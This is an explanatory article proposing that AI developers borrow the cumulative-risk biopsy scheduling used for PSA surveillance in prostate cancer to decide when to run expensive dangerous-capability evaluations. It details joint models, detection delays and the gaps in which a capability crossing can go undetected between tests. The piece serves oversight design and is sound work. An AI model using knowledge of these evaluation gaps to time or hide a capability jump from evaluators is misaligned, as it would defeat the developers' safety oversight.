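# Using cheap signals to decide when to run expensive AI safety evaluations: lessons from PSA-triggered biopsies

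## What is risk-triggered evaluation, and what problem does it address?

Risk-triggered evaluation is a way of deciding when to run an expensive test. The evaluator takes cheap measurements often, uses them to estimate the probability that an important event has happened since the last expensive test came back negative, and orders the next expensive test once that probability passes an agreed limit. Biostatisticians developed the idea in detail for men with low-risk prostate cancer, for whom the cheap measurement is a blood test and the expensive test is a biopsy. Companies that build advanced AI face a similar decision. Automated tests of a new model cost little, but a thorough check for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, takes experts, time and money.

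In both prostate cancer screening and AI safety evaluation, the conclusive test is too expensive to run all the time, and the cheaper test that can be run that often is inconclusive. No one can observe the event being tested for as it happens, so it is discovered only when someone runs the expensive test, perhaps long afterwards.

### The blood test and the biopsy

Screening finds many prostate tumours that would never have harmed the men who have them. Doctors therefore commonly advise men with low-grade tumours to put off surgery or radiotherapy and join an active surveillance programme, in which clinicians monitor the tumour and treat it only if it progresses. The routine check is a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate makes. A high or rising PSA level may mean the cancer is progressing, but infection or harmless enlargement of the gland can also raise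 it. A biopsy is far more reliable. A doctor takes tissue from the prostate with a needle, and a pathologist grades how abnormal the cells look on the Gleason scale. A score above 6 counts as progression, and doctors then advise treatment.

The largest programme of this kind, Prostate Cancer Research International Active Surveillance (PRIAS), involves more than 100 medical centres in 17 countries. *Personalized Decision Making for Biopsies in Prostate Cancer Active Surveillance Programs* (Tomer, Rizopoulos and colleagues, 2019) used ten years of its records, covering 5,270 men, 46,015 PSA readings and 866 detected progressions. PRIAS schedules a PSA blood test every three months for the first two years and every six months after that. It schedules biopsies much less often because they hurt and can cause complications. Many men still skip biopsies, which delays the discovery of any progression.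 About half of the men do not progress within ten years. On the yearly schedule that many programmes use, each man in that half would have ten biopsies that found no progression.

Some delay in finding progression is tolerable. Tomer and colleagues rely on earlier estimates that a delay of 12 to 14 months is unlikely to make a patient's outcome much worse.

### Checkpoints and capability tests

Developers save copies of an AI model during and after training. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and checkpoints that descend from one another, or follow one another at one developer, form a lineage. In the PSA analogy, the lineage corresponds to the patient. A lineage can be long. According to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), a paper on more efficient benchmarking, modern training pipelines often produce hundreds or thousands of candidate models.

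The developer wants to know whether the lineage has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The crossing is the true moment when the lineage reaches that threshold, which the developer does not observe. Proxy signals are scores from automated tests that correlate with the dangerous capability but do not establish it. The confirmatory evaluation is the thorough test used to decide whether the lineage has reached the threshold. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe tests that range from multiple-choice questions to human uplift trials, in which people attempt a difficult or dangerous task with an AI system's help. They acknowledge that developers cannot run evaluations constantly in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar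 division between automated "Scalable Evaluations" and expert "Deep Dives", though Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

In cybersecurity, for example, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, a cheap test, directs the model to code in which the testers have planted flaws. A model that fails even with that help is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but success is only weak evidence of danger. CyberGym, which appears to be the most expensive test in the comparison, makes the model do the whole task on a large and varied set of vulnerabilities.

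The expensive test is not always decisive in either field. Pathologists can disagree about the Gleason grade of a biopsy. A confirmatory evaluation can miss a capability because its result depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that evaluators use to draw out the most a model can do. OpenAI therefore treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability. Some risks also cannot be tested directly. Evaluators cannot safely let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a chatbot, so they use substitutes such as questions about how to synthesise a pathogen.

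### A timeline of eight weeks

Suppose a developer runs a confirmatory evaluation in week 0 and finds no dangerous capability. The lineage crosses the threshold in week 5. The next confirmatory evaluation, in week 8, is positive.

| Week | What happens | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confirmatory evaluation, negative | No crossing yet |
| 1–4 | Cheap tests on new checkpoints | At best, a probability of crossing |
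| 5 | The crossing | Still only a probability |
| 8 | Confirmatory evaluation, positive | The crossing fell between weeks 0 and 8 |

The detection delay is the time from the event to the test that reveals it, here three weeks. The burden is the number, cost and side effects of the confirmatory tests. *Personalized schedules for surveillance of low‐risk prostate cancer patients* (Tomer, Nieboer and colleagues, 2018) measures it by counting biopsies. The last row of the table shows interval censoring, the statistical term for knowing that an event fell between two tests without knowing when. As a result, the delay can't be observed. Week 5 appears in the table only because the example is invented, and Tomer and colleagues had to simulate patients to measure how late each biopsy schedule would find progression.

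Two more terms describe the state of knowledge between tests. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment, among those in whom it has not yet occurred. The cumulative risk is the probability that the event has occurred since the last negative confirmatory test. The simplest case is a hazard that never changes, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) illustrates with radioactive decay: the chance of having escaped the event so far shrinks exponentially. With a constant hazard $h$ per week, the cumulative risk $t$ weeks after a negative test is

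$$R(t) = 1 - e^{-ht}.$$

A negative result sets $R$ back to zero, provided that the confirmatory test is reliable.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated that family of models High in cybersecurity, a level below Critical. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary results, it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. By publication date, the positive finding came 54 days after the last negative one and 25 days after the warning. The 54-day window is rough because Astra was a different model from GPT-5.6 and may have reached the threshold inside the company before July 9.

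### Three rules for ordering the next test

The oldest rule is a fixed schedule, such as a biopsy every year or a confirmatory evaluation after a set number of months. It needs no risk model, and the date is not open to dispute. But it treats every patient or model lineage alike, so it tests those that change slowly too often and may test those that change quickly too late.

A raw-signal trigger calls for the expensive test when the cheap signal passes a cut-off. PRIAS adds one to a fixed schedule. Biopsies are due in years 1, 4, 7 and 10 and every five years thereafter, but a man moves to yearly biopsies if his PSA doubling time is between zero and ten years. Clinicians calculate the doubling time from a straight line through the logarithms of his readings. Several AI proposals have this form or come close to it. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests. *Evaluating AI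 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework with "alert thresholds", meant to give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards; adding a cut-off would make this a raw-signal trigger too. If such a trigger is used alone and the signal misses the event, no test takes place, however long ago the last one was.

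A trigger on cumulative risk combines the readings with the time since the last negative test. Tomer and colleagues do this with a joint model, which fits repeated measurements and the time to an event together so that the measurements inform the estimate of the time. The doctor orders a biopsy when the cumulative risk exceeds a threshold, κ. Setting κ at 10% means treating a missed progression as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

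This rule leads to a test even when the signal is flat, because risk accumulates with time. Suppose the hazard is 1.4% a week and κ is 10%. If the cheap tests show nothing new, the cumulative risk is 9.3% in week 7 and 10.6% in week 8, so the developer runs the confirmatory evaluation in week 8, as in the timeline above. Tomer and colleagues give a medical example from 2019 that looks similar. A man had his last negative biopsy 2.6 years into surveillance. At year 4 his estimated risk was 7.8%, too low for a biopsy at a κ of 10%. At year 5.3 it was 13.5%, which was high enough. His doctors had new readings by then, so the signal may not have been flat. But if his hazard had stayed at the average implied by the 7.8% figure, his risk at year 5.3 would have been about 14.5%, so elapsed time is enough to explain the change of decision.

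The next table extends the invented example. It compares a fixed schedule of one test every 12 weeks, an alert on the raw signal, and a cumulative-risk trigger at 10%. The developer checks the signal weekly.

| Case | Every 12 weeks | Raw-signal alert | Cumulative risk above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing in week 5, signal stays flat (hazard 1.4% a week) | Week 12, 7 weeks late | No test | Week 8, 3 weeks late |
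| Crossing in week 5, signal jumps at once (hazard estimate rises to 5.6% a week) | Week 12, 7 weeks late | Week 5, no delay | Week 6, 1 week late |
| No crossing in 48 weeks, reassuring signal (hazard 0.7% a week) | 4 tests | No test | 3 tests |

The table does not clearly favor any one method. A fixed eight-week schedule would have matched the cumulative-risk trigger in the first case, but would have required six tests in the last. The raw-signal alert is the fastest of the three when the signal is good and useless when it is not. The cumulative-risk trigger is a little slower, but it protects against a poor signal. If the signal is flat, it becomes a fixed schedule with an interval of $-\ln(1-\kappa)/h$, about seven and a half weeks here. The test date then depends entirely on the hazard estimated beforehand, and if that estimate is far too low, the trigger offers little protection.

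### Fewer tests without missed jumps

The trigger's usefulness to an AI developer depends on how much testing burden it saves compared with a sensible fixed schedule, and on whether it still promptly catches capability jumps, which are large rises between one checkpoint and the next. These aims conflict because a higher κ saves tests but lengthens delays in catching jumps.

The second question is harder for AI. Prostate cancer progresses slowly, and a year's delay is usually bearable. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, a model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development, so each week of delay is a week of development without the safeguards the company's own rules require. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will not leap far ahead when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. That assumption does not limit how much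 capabilities can change in a calendar month, because the inputs themselves may start to grow much faster.

Applying the medical method to AI remains a proposal. Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no study that fits a joint model to AI checkpoints, though they would miss work inside companies or on blogs. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) uses parts of the same method, interval censoring and a threshold on learned cumulative risk, to decide when an AI agent in the middle of a task should hand over to a stronger model. Most work on reducing the amount of testing concerns models already being tested. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* ends a single evaluation early once there is enough data, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) infers a model's missing benchmark scores from a few measured ones.

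The nearest formal work is a theoretical model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, which deals with lags in noticing that AI systems have crossed a danger threshold. They place capability on a single scale $y$ and give the tests a sensitivity $r(y)$ at each level. If the true level is $y_t$ and the threshold is $y^*$, the probability that the tests reveal the crossing is

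$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The probability that an evaluation detects a crossing is close to zero just past the threshold and grows as the system moves further beyond it. An evaluation soon after a crossing may therefore miss it, even if it was triggered in the right week. Bova and colleagues examine how sensitive the tests need to be at each level of danger, but they do not use cheap signals to decide when to run the next evaluation.

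## How does a joint model turn PSA readings into a biopsy decision?

A joint model combines two regressions. The first fits a smooth curve through each man's test results, and the second relates that curve to the rate at which his cancer progresses. Tomer and colleagues fitted both at once to the PRIAS records. For a new patient, the model gives the probability that his cancer has progressed since his last negative biopsy, and the doctor compares that probability with the threshold κ.

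Besides PSA, the model uses the digital rectal examination, in which a doctor feels the prostate for a tumour. PRIAS schedules one every six months.

### A curve for each man

A few men have very high PSA values, so Tomer and colleagues work with $\log_2(\text{PSA}+1)$. One unit on this scale is a doubling of PSA + 1. For man $i$, $t$ years into surveillance, the model is

$$\log_2\{\text{PSA}_i(t)+1\} = m_i(t) + \varepsilon_i(t),$$

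$$m_i(t) = \beta_0 + b_{0i} + \sum_{k=1}^{4}(\beta_k + b_{ki})\,B_k(t) + \beta_5(\text{Age}_i - 70) + \beta_6(\text{Age}_i - 70)^2.$$

Here $m_i(t)$ is the underlying level and $\varepsilon_i(t)$ is the error in a single reading. The functions $B_k$ are splines, which let the curve bend. They are made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly, here at 0.1, 0.7 and 4 years. The coefficients $\beta$ describe the average man, and the random effects $b$ describe how man $i$ differs from that average. A regression with both kinds of term is called a mixed-effects model. A man with only two readings gets a curve close to the average one, and his own readings count for more as they accumulate.

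The errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. This allows most of a sudden PSA spike, such as one from an infection, to be treated as error. Under normal errors, a reading far from the curve would be almost impossible, so the fitted curve would shift a long way towards the spike.

The rectal examination has a yes-or-no result: either the tumour is above stage T1c, meaning that the doctor can feel it, or it is not. The model gives the probability $p_i(t)$ of a "yes" a logistic curve, whose log odds follow a straight line:

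$$d_i(t) = \log\frac{p_i(t)}{1-p_i(t)} = \beta_{0d} + b_{0di} + (\beta_{1d} + b_{1di})\,t + \text{age terms}.$$

A "yes" is rare, since 92% of the examinations in PRIAS found stage T1c. The model links the two curves by drawing all seven random effects from one multivariate normal distribution, so a man's PSA readings also affect his estimated odds of a "yes".

### From the curves to a hazard

The second regression multiplies a baseline hazard $h_0(t)$, common to all the men, by a factor that depends on the individual:

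$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\exp\{\gamma_1(\text{Age}_i-70) + \gamma_2(\text{Age}_i-70)^2 + \alpha_1 d_i(t) + \alpha_2 m_i(t) + \alpha_3 m_i'(t)\}.$$

The last term contains the PSA velocity $m_i'(t)$, the slope of the man's curve at that moment. Velocity and examination odds were both statistically significantly associated with progression. Moving from the first to the third quartile of velocity, from −0.03 to 0.16 units a year, multiplies the hazard by 1.94. For a man with the median PSA of 5.6 ng/mL, the lower velocity means a fall to about 5.5 over a year, and the higher one means a rise to about 6.4. Moving from the first to the third quartile of the examination odds multiplies the hazard by 1.40.

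The hazard depends on the error-free trend rather than the raw readings, for two reasons. The model needs a value at every moment, but the blood tests are three to six months apart. The readings are also noisy, and noise distorts the velocity most. The 1.94-fold rise implies that the velocity coefficient, $\alpha_3$, is about 3.5. Suppose an infection lifts a man's reading from 5.6 to 8 ng/mL between two tests three months apart. The raw slope is then 1.8 units a year, which would multiply his hazard by about 500 with that coefficient. In a model fitted to raw slopes, noise would hide most of the relation and shrink the estimated coefficient towards zero. The smooth curve avoids both problems. It also captures a recent bend in the trend, which the straight line behind the PSA doubling time misses.

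The PRIAS records never contain the moment of progression itself, so the fitting has to work with intervals. Write

$$S_i(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h_i(u)\,du\right)$$

for the probability that man $i$ has not progressed by time $t$. If his biopsy was negative in year 1 and positive in year 4, he contributes $S_i(1) - S_i(4)$ to the likelihood, the probability that progression fell between the two. A man whose latest biopsy, in year 4, was negative contributes $S_i(4)$.

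PRIAS orders more frequent biopsies for men whose PSA rises quickly, so the width of the interval depends on the PSA. In their 2018 paper, Tomer and colleagues argue that this does not bias the estimates if the model is correctly specified, because the likelihood includes the full PSA history. They could not prove that the model was correctly specified, but when they varied the specification, for example by moving the knots of the splines, velocity remained a stronger predictor than the PSA level each time.

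### The risk since the last negative biopsy

Let $t$ be the time of the last negative biopsy and $s$ the time of the current visit. If the man's hazard were known exactly, the probability that he has progressed by $s$, given that he had not by $t$, would be

$$\frac{S(t)-S(s)}{S(t)} = 1-\frac{S(s)}{S(t)} = 1-\exp\left(-\int_t^s h(u)\,du\right).$$

Nobody knows the hazard exactly. The man's random effects $b$ are uncertain, and so are the parameters $\theta$ that all the men share. The model therefore averages the risk over the posterior distribution, which gives every possible value a weight according to how well it agrees with the data. Tomer, Nieboer and colleagues (2022), in *Shared decision making of burdensome surveillance tests using personalized schedules*, write the average out in full:

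$$R(s\mid t) = \iint \left\{1-\frac{S(s\mid b,\theta)}{S(t\mid b,\theta)}\right\} p(b\mid T^*>t,\,\mathcal{Y}(s),\,\theta)\;p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\;db\,d\theta.$$

Here $T^*$ is the true time of progression, $\mathcal{Y}(s)$ is the man's own readings up to the visit, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the records of the men used to fit the model. A computer approximates the integral by simulation. It draws a set of parameters, then a set of random effects that fits the man's readings, and calculates the risk for that pair. It repeats this many times and averages the risks.

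Statisticians call this dynamic prediction because the estimate changes with every visit. A new PSA reading changes the weights on the random effects, which changes the estimated curve for the whole period since the last biopsy. The model therefore revises its estimate of the risk that had already built up. $s$ also moves forward, which adds to the integral.

An invented example with only two kinds of men shows the size of these effects. Slow cases have a hazard of 3% a year and fast ones 12%. Two years after a negative biopsy, the risk is 5.8% for a slow case and 21.3% for a fast one. If a man is equally likely to be either, his risk is the average, 13.6%, and at a κ of 10% he needs a biopsy. If he then has a PSA reading that is three times as likely in a slow case, the weights become 75% and 25%. His risk drops to 9.7%, which is below κ, so the biopsy can wait.

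If the doctor does a biopsy anyway and it is negative, the risk returns to zero. The result also raises the probability that the man is a slow case from 75% to 78%, because a fast case would be more likely to have progressed by then.

In the PRIAS data, recent biopsies affected the schedule more than recent PSA readings did. Tomer and colleagues follow one man whose PSA was falling and who had a negative biopsy between year 3 and year 4.5. Before that biopsy, the proposed time for his next one was 3.05 years. Afterwards it was 14.73 years, even though the automatically chosen risk threshold had tightened from 6% to 4%.

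The time since the last biopsy also affects the risk. The man whose risk rose from 7.8% at year 4 to 13.5% at year 5.3 needed a biopsy because another 1.3 years had passed. His estimated average hazard since his last biopsy had fallen slightly, from 5.8% to 5.4% a year.

### The wait under a constant hazard

When the hazard has a constant value $\lambda$, the trigger reduces to a fixed schedule, and the wait between biopsies is

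$$w = \frac{-\ln(1-\kappa)}{\lambda}.$$

With κ at 10% and a hazard of 5% a year, the wait is 2.1 years. A man at the third quartile of PSA velocity has 1.94 times the hazard of a man at the first quartile. If the man at the first quartile has a hazard of 5%, the man at the third has a hazard of 9.7% and a wait of 1.1 years. The middle column of the table uses 6.9%, the constant hazard at which half the men progress within ten years, about the proportion who did in PRIAS.

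| Risk threshold κ | Hazard 5% a year | Hazard 6.9% a year | Hazard 9.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 15% | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |

Surveillance programmes advise waiting at least a year between biopsies. At a κ of 5%, that rule would override the model in two of the three columns, and all three men would have a biopsy about once a year. The PSA signal makes a practical difference only at the higher thresholds.

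The signal is also weak. Tomer and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well their 2018 model ranked patients. The AUC is the probability that a man whose cancer progresses gets a higher predicted risk than one whose cancer does not. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model scored 0.61, 0.65 and 0.59 in the first three years. One man's PSA curve is therefore not safe to read much into, and the biopsy decision has to depend in good part on the time since his last biopsy.

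Adding other signals to PSA readings helps. In *Personalized Dynamic Prediction Model for Biopsy Timing in Patients With Prostate Cancer*, de Vos, Nieboer and colleagues (2025) added scan results, prostate volume and earlier benign biopsies to a PRIAS joint model. The model's AUC was between 0.81 and 0.84 in PRIAS, but ranged from 0.52 to 0.90 in nine other groups of patients. Volume matters because a large healthy prostate also makes a lot of PSA. At a given PSA level, a doubling of prostate volume is associated with a 44% lower hazard. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of PSA velocity raises the hazard only 1.24-fold in this model. The 2019 model used a different set of patients, but some of its apparent velocity effect may have been due to factors it left out.

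### Two ways to set κ, and a later one

The first method starts from the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. Let $M$ be the harm of leaving a progression undiscovered and $U$ the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. Without a biopsy, the expected harm is $R \times M$. With one, it is $(1-R)\times U$. The biopsy is the better choice when

$$R > \frac{U}{U+M}.$$

This explains the nine-to-one ratio for a κ of 10%. A κ of 5% gives a ratio of 19, and a κ of 15% gives a ratio between five and six. The rule is appealing because a patient and his doctor can discuss the ratio directly. Its weakness is that $M$ is a single number, so a progression from last week counts as much as one from two years ago.

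The second method looks for the threshold that best separates men who have progressed from men who have not. It uses two quantities. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of progressed men whom the threshold sends for a biopsy, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of men sent for a biopsy who have in fact progressed. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{TPR}\times\text{PPV}}{\text{TPR}+\text{PPV}}.$$

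At each visit, Tomer and colleagues calculate the score for many values of the threshold κ and choose the one that scores highest, so the threshold changes over time.

Suppose 15 of 100 hypothetical patients have progressed. A low biopsy threshold sends 60 men for a biopsy and finds 14 of the 15, while a high threshold sends 20 and finds 9.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed progressions | 1 | 6 |
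| Unnecessary biopsies | 46 | 11 |
| F1 score | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Total harm, with a missed progression counted nine times | 55 | 65 |

Using the F1 score leads to the high threshold, while using the harm ratio leads to the low one. The F1 score does not account for how bad a missed progression is, so it is a questionable guide when misses are much worse than false alarms. In the 2019 simulations, choosing the threshold by F1 score led to fewer biopsies and later detection than a fixed 10% threshold.

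By 2022 Tomer and colleagues had moved away from accuracy measures because, in their view, these describe a population rather than what a given patient can expect. Their later method plans all of a man's future biopsies at once. It goes through his future visits in order and schedules a biopsy at the first one where his predicted risk reaches κ. It then assumes the result will be negative, resets the risk to zero and continues. In their example, the last biopsy was at 1.5 years, visits are yearly from 2.5 years and κ is 12%, which puts the planned biopsies at 3.5 and 5.5 years. For each κ, the model then predicts how many biopsies the man would need before one found progression, and how late that detection would be.

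The ideal is a single biopsy at the moment of progression. Yang, Rizopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Biopsy Schedules Using an Interval‐Censored Cause‐Specific Joint Model*, choose the κ whose schedule comes closest to it, by minimising

$$\sqrt{\lambda_1\,(E[N]-1)^2 + \lambda_2\,E[D]^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of biopsies, $D$ the delay in years, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. They set both weights to 1, so one surplus biopsy counts as much as a year's delay. That is a value judgement as well, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to compare without better evidence on how delay affects survival. They suggest adding a maximum acceptable delay, which is perhaps easier to agree on than a weight.

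A partially observable Markov decision process, a technique for choosing actions when the true state is hidden, is the usual candidate for improving on a fixed threshold. Tomer and colleagues point out that when there are only two states (progressed or not) and two actions (test or wait), the optimal plan from such a process is itself a threshold on the probability of progression.

### Aiming at the time of progression

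In their 2018 paper, Tomer and colleagues instead looked for the single best time $u$ for the next biopsy, given the predicted distribution of the progression time $T^*$. The best time depends on the loss function, which sets the penalty for a biopsy before or after $T^*$. It is the mean of the distribution if the penalty is the squared error $(T^*-u)^2$, and the median if the penalty is the absolute error $|T^*-u|$.

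Both penalties treat a biopsy that is a year late like one that is a year early. A third loss function drops the symmetry and charges $k_1$ for each year late and $k_2$ for each year early. The best time is then the moment when the cumulative risk reaches

$$\frac{k_2}{k_1+k_2}.$$

If a late biopsy is nine times as bad as an early one, this method is equivalent to using a risk threshold of 10%. The median schedule treats the two as equally bad, which gives a threshold of 50%.

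With a constant hazard of 5% a year, the biopsy comes after 2.1 years under the 10% rule, 13.9 under the median rule and 20 under the mean rule. Scheduling a biopsy for the expected time makes sense only if the prediction is precise, which it rarely is early in surveillance. Tomer and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that uses the median unless the distribution's 2.5% point is more than three years earlier, in which case it uses the risk threshold. Three years is the longest possible delay under the ordinary PRIAS schedule in the first decade.

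### Men who leave for treatment

Some men choose surgery or radiotherapy before any biopsy has shown progression. Yang and colleagues analysed 833 men in the Canary Prostate Active Surveillance Study, an American programme, and 87 of them did so. Treatment is a competing event because it removes the chance of observing progression under surveillance. A man who sees his PSA rise may ask for treatment, and he is also more likely to progress. An analysis that assumes he left surveillance for reasons unrelated to his cancer can therefore get the risk of progression wrong.

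Yang and colleagues' interval-censored cause-specific joint model has two hazards, one for progression and one for early treatment. Each has its own baseline and coefficients, but both depend on the same biomarker curves. The model handles the timing of the two events differently because the records give the exact date of treatment but only an interval for progression. If a man started treatment early, the likelihood also allows for the possibility that he had progressed since his last biopsy.

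If $H_P$ and $H_T$ are the cumulative hazards of progression and treatment, the probability that an untreated man who is now at visit $v$, with a last negative biopsy at $t$, progresses by a later time $s$ without having been treated first is

$$\frac{\int_t^s h_P(u)\exp[-H_P(u)-H_T\{\max(u,v)\}]\,du}{\exp[-H_P(t)-H_T(v)]}.$$

For a decision at the current visit, $s$ equals $v$, so the treatment terms cancel and the expression reduces to the usual $1-S(s)/S(t)$, with $S$ calculated from the progression hazard alone. The competing event still affects the decision, but only through the estimated coefficients.

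Yang and colleagues also tried a second biomarker, the share of a biopsy's tissue samples that contain cancer. Doubling this share from 15% to 30% raised the hazard of progression 2.66-fold, whereas doubling the PSA level from 5 to 10 ng/mL raised it only 1.26-fold in the same model. So even when a biopsy is negative, the degree to which it was negative is one of the best predictors of later progression.

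### Biopsies that miss progression

The formulas so far all assume that a negative biopsy is correct, but a needle samples only part of the prostate and can miss cancer. In *Comparison of biopsy under‐sampling and annual progression using hidden markov models*, Li, Denton and colleagues (2020) used data from four surveillance programmes to estimate how often biopsies miss progressed cancer. In a hidden Markov model, the true state can change from year to year but is never observed directly, and the tests give imperfect evidence of it. Some men later had their prostates removed, which provided a check because pathologists could grade the whole gland. The estimated sensitivity, the share of progressed cancers that a biopsy detects, ranged from 72% to 79% across the programmes and was 76% in PRIAS. False positives were very rare.

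A negative result should therefore lower the risk without resetting it to zero. If the risk before the biopsy was 10% and the sensitivity is 76%, the risk after a negative result is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.24}{0.10\times0.24+0.90} = 2.6\%.$$

With a hazard of 5% a year, the risk returns to 10% after 1.6 years instead of 2.1. At a sensitivity of 50%, it would take one year. That sensitivity is plausible, since *Exploring the relation of active surveillance schedules and prostate cancer mortality* considered sensitivities from 40% to 70% when matching a simulation to the Canary records.

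Missed progressions also make the progression times used to fit the model less certain. Suppose a man's third biopsy is the first positive one. If biopsies were perfect, he must have progressed between the second and the third. With a sensitivity of 76%, he may have progressed earlier and been missed once or twice, so the likelihood has to include those possibilities with smaller weights. The 2025 model of Yang and colleagues does not include them. *A Bayesian Joint Modelling for Misclassified Interval-censoring and Competing Risks* (Yang, Rizopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion model that adds a correction for false negatives to the two competing hazards.

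An older approach estimates the hidden state of the cancer directly, without modeling the progression time. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Prediction of Latent Health States* (2015) combines PSA readings, biopsies and, where available, the examination of the removed prostate. It also models whether each biopsy took place, because men who skip biopsies may differ in their true state from men who don't.

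A correction that uses a single sensitivity still assumes that each biopsy has the same chance of finding the cancer, whatever the earlier ones missed. But several biopsies in a row could miss a tumour in a part of the gland that the needle tends not to reach. Some kinds of cancer are also much harder to find than others. *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy*, a review of how grades change between biopsy and surgery, cites a sensitivity of only 34% for the cribriform pattern, a growth pattern linked to recurrence after surgery. For such a tumour, a second negative biopsy is much less reassuring than the formula implies.

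## How many biopsies did the method save, and how late was progression found?

Tomer and colleagues (2019) compared biopsy schedules in a simulation built from the PRIAS records. A rule with a 10% risk threshold reduced the median number of biopsies over ten years from 10, on a yearly schedule, to 4. It also increased the median delay in finding progression from 0.5 to 0.7 years, or by about ten weeks. Most of the evidence for the method still comes from simulations of this kind.

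### The simulated programmes

The PRIAS records do not directly show how many biopsies the method would have saved or how late it would have found progression. The 5,270 men had their biopsies on the PRIAS schedule, so nobody knows what another schedule would have found. The exact delay is also unknown for the 866 men who progressed, because the records show only that they progressed between two biopsies (interval censoring).

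Tomer and colleagues simulated 500 surveillance programmes of 1,000 men each. They used the joint model fitted to PRIAS to generate each man's true time of progression, along with PSA readings and rectal examinations on the usual PRIAS dates. In each programme, they fitted a new joint model to 750 of the men and used it to schedule biopsies for the other 250, giving 125,000 test patients. At each visit, a man had a biopsy if his estimated risk exceeded the threshold and at least a year had passed since his last one. Biopsies continued until one found progression or ten years had passed. Tomer and colleagues also tested several fixed schedules and PRIAS's own schedule on the same men.

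*A Personalized, Risk-Based Approach to Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer* (Lodder, Remmers and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results and gives a slightly longer delay in finding progression at the 10% threshold than the 0.7 years in the original paper.

| Schedule | Median biopsies in ten years | Median delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 10 | 0.5 |
| Risk above 5% | 6 | 0.6 |
| Risk above 10% | 4 | 0.75 |
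| PRIAS protocol | 4 | 0.75 |
| Threshold chosen by F1 score | 2 | 0.9 |

The delay per biopsy saved grows as the threshold rises. Moving from the yearly schedule to a 5% threshold saves four biopsies and delays finding progression by about five weeks. Raising the threshold to 10% saves only two more biopsies and adds about eight more weeks of delay.

The 10% rule is no better than PRIAS's existing protocol on these two medians. The large reduction in biopsies is relative to a yearly schedule.

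### Who was spared the biopsies

The overall median of 10 biopsies on the yearly schedule comes from the half of the simulated men who did not progress. The headline saving of six biopsies is therefore the saving for a man who never progressed, while the headline delay applies only to men who did.

Tomer and colleagues split the results by speed of progression:

- **Slow progressors**, the half who did not progress in ten years, went from 10 biopsies to a median of 4. The PRIAS protocol gave them 6, so the 10% rule does beat it for this group.
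- **Fast progressors**, the 30% who progressed within 3.5 years, typically saved one biopsy. Their median delay was 0.7 years, against 0.6 on the yearly schedule.
- **Intermediate progressors**, the remaining 20%, had a median of 7 biopsies on the yearly schedule. The 10% rule typically saved them one biopsy compared with the PRIAS protocol, with the same median delay of 0.7 years.

Fast progressors could avoid few biopsies, since yearly biopsies would find their cancer by the fourth biopsy at the latest. As a rough estimate, if we treat the medians as averages, then out of 100 men, the 50 slow progressors would avoid 300 biopsies and the 30 fast progressors would avoid 30. Even if the 20 intermediate progressors each avoided all seven of theirs, the slow progressors would account for nearly two thirds of the biopsies avoided.

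The method therefore saves biopsies mainly among men who don't need them. It doesn't find progression sooner than yearly biopsies do, and the number of biopsies it saves depends on how many men never progress.

### Why the delay was tolerable

At the 10% threshold, three quarters of the delays were a year or less, within the 12 to 14 months that Tomer and colleagues considered tolerable. Delays were somewhat longer for intermediate progressors, a quarter of whom waited at least 1.3 years (nearly 16 months), the same as under the PRIAS protocol.

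One of the studies behind the 14-month limit was also a computer simulation. The limit has since become looser. In *Personalised biopsy schedules based on risk of Gleason upgrading*, Tomer, Nieboer and colleagues (2020) treat three years as the longest acceptable delay. They cite work suggesting that intervals of two to three years between biopsies cause limited harm after a first negative biopsy at one year.

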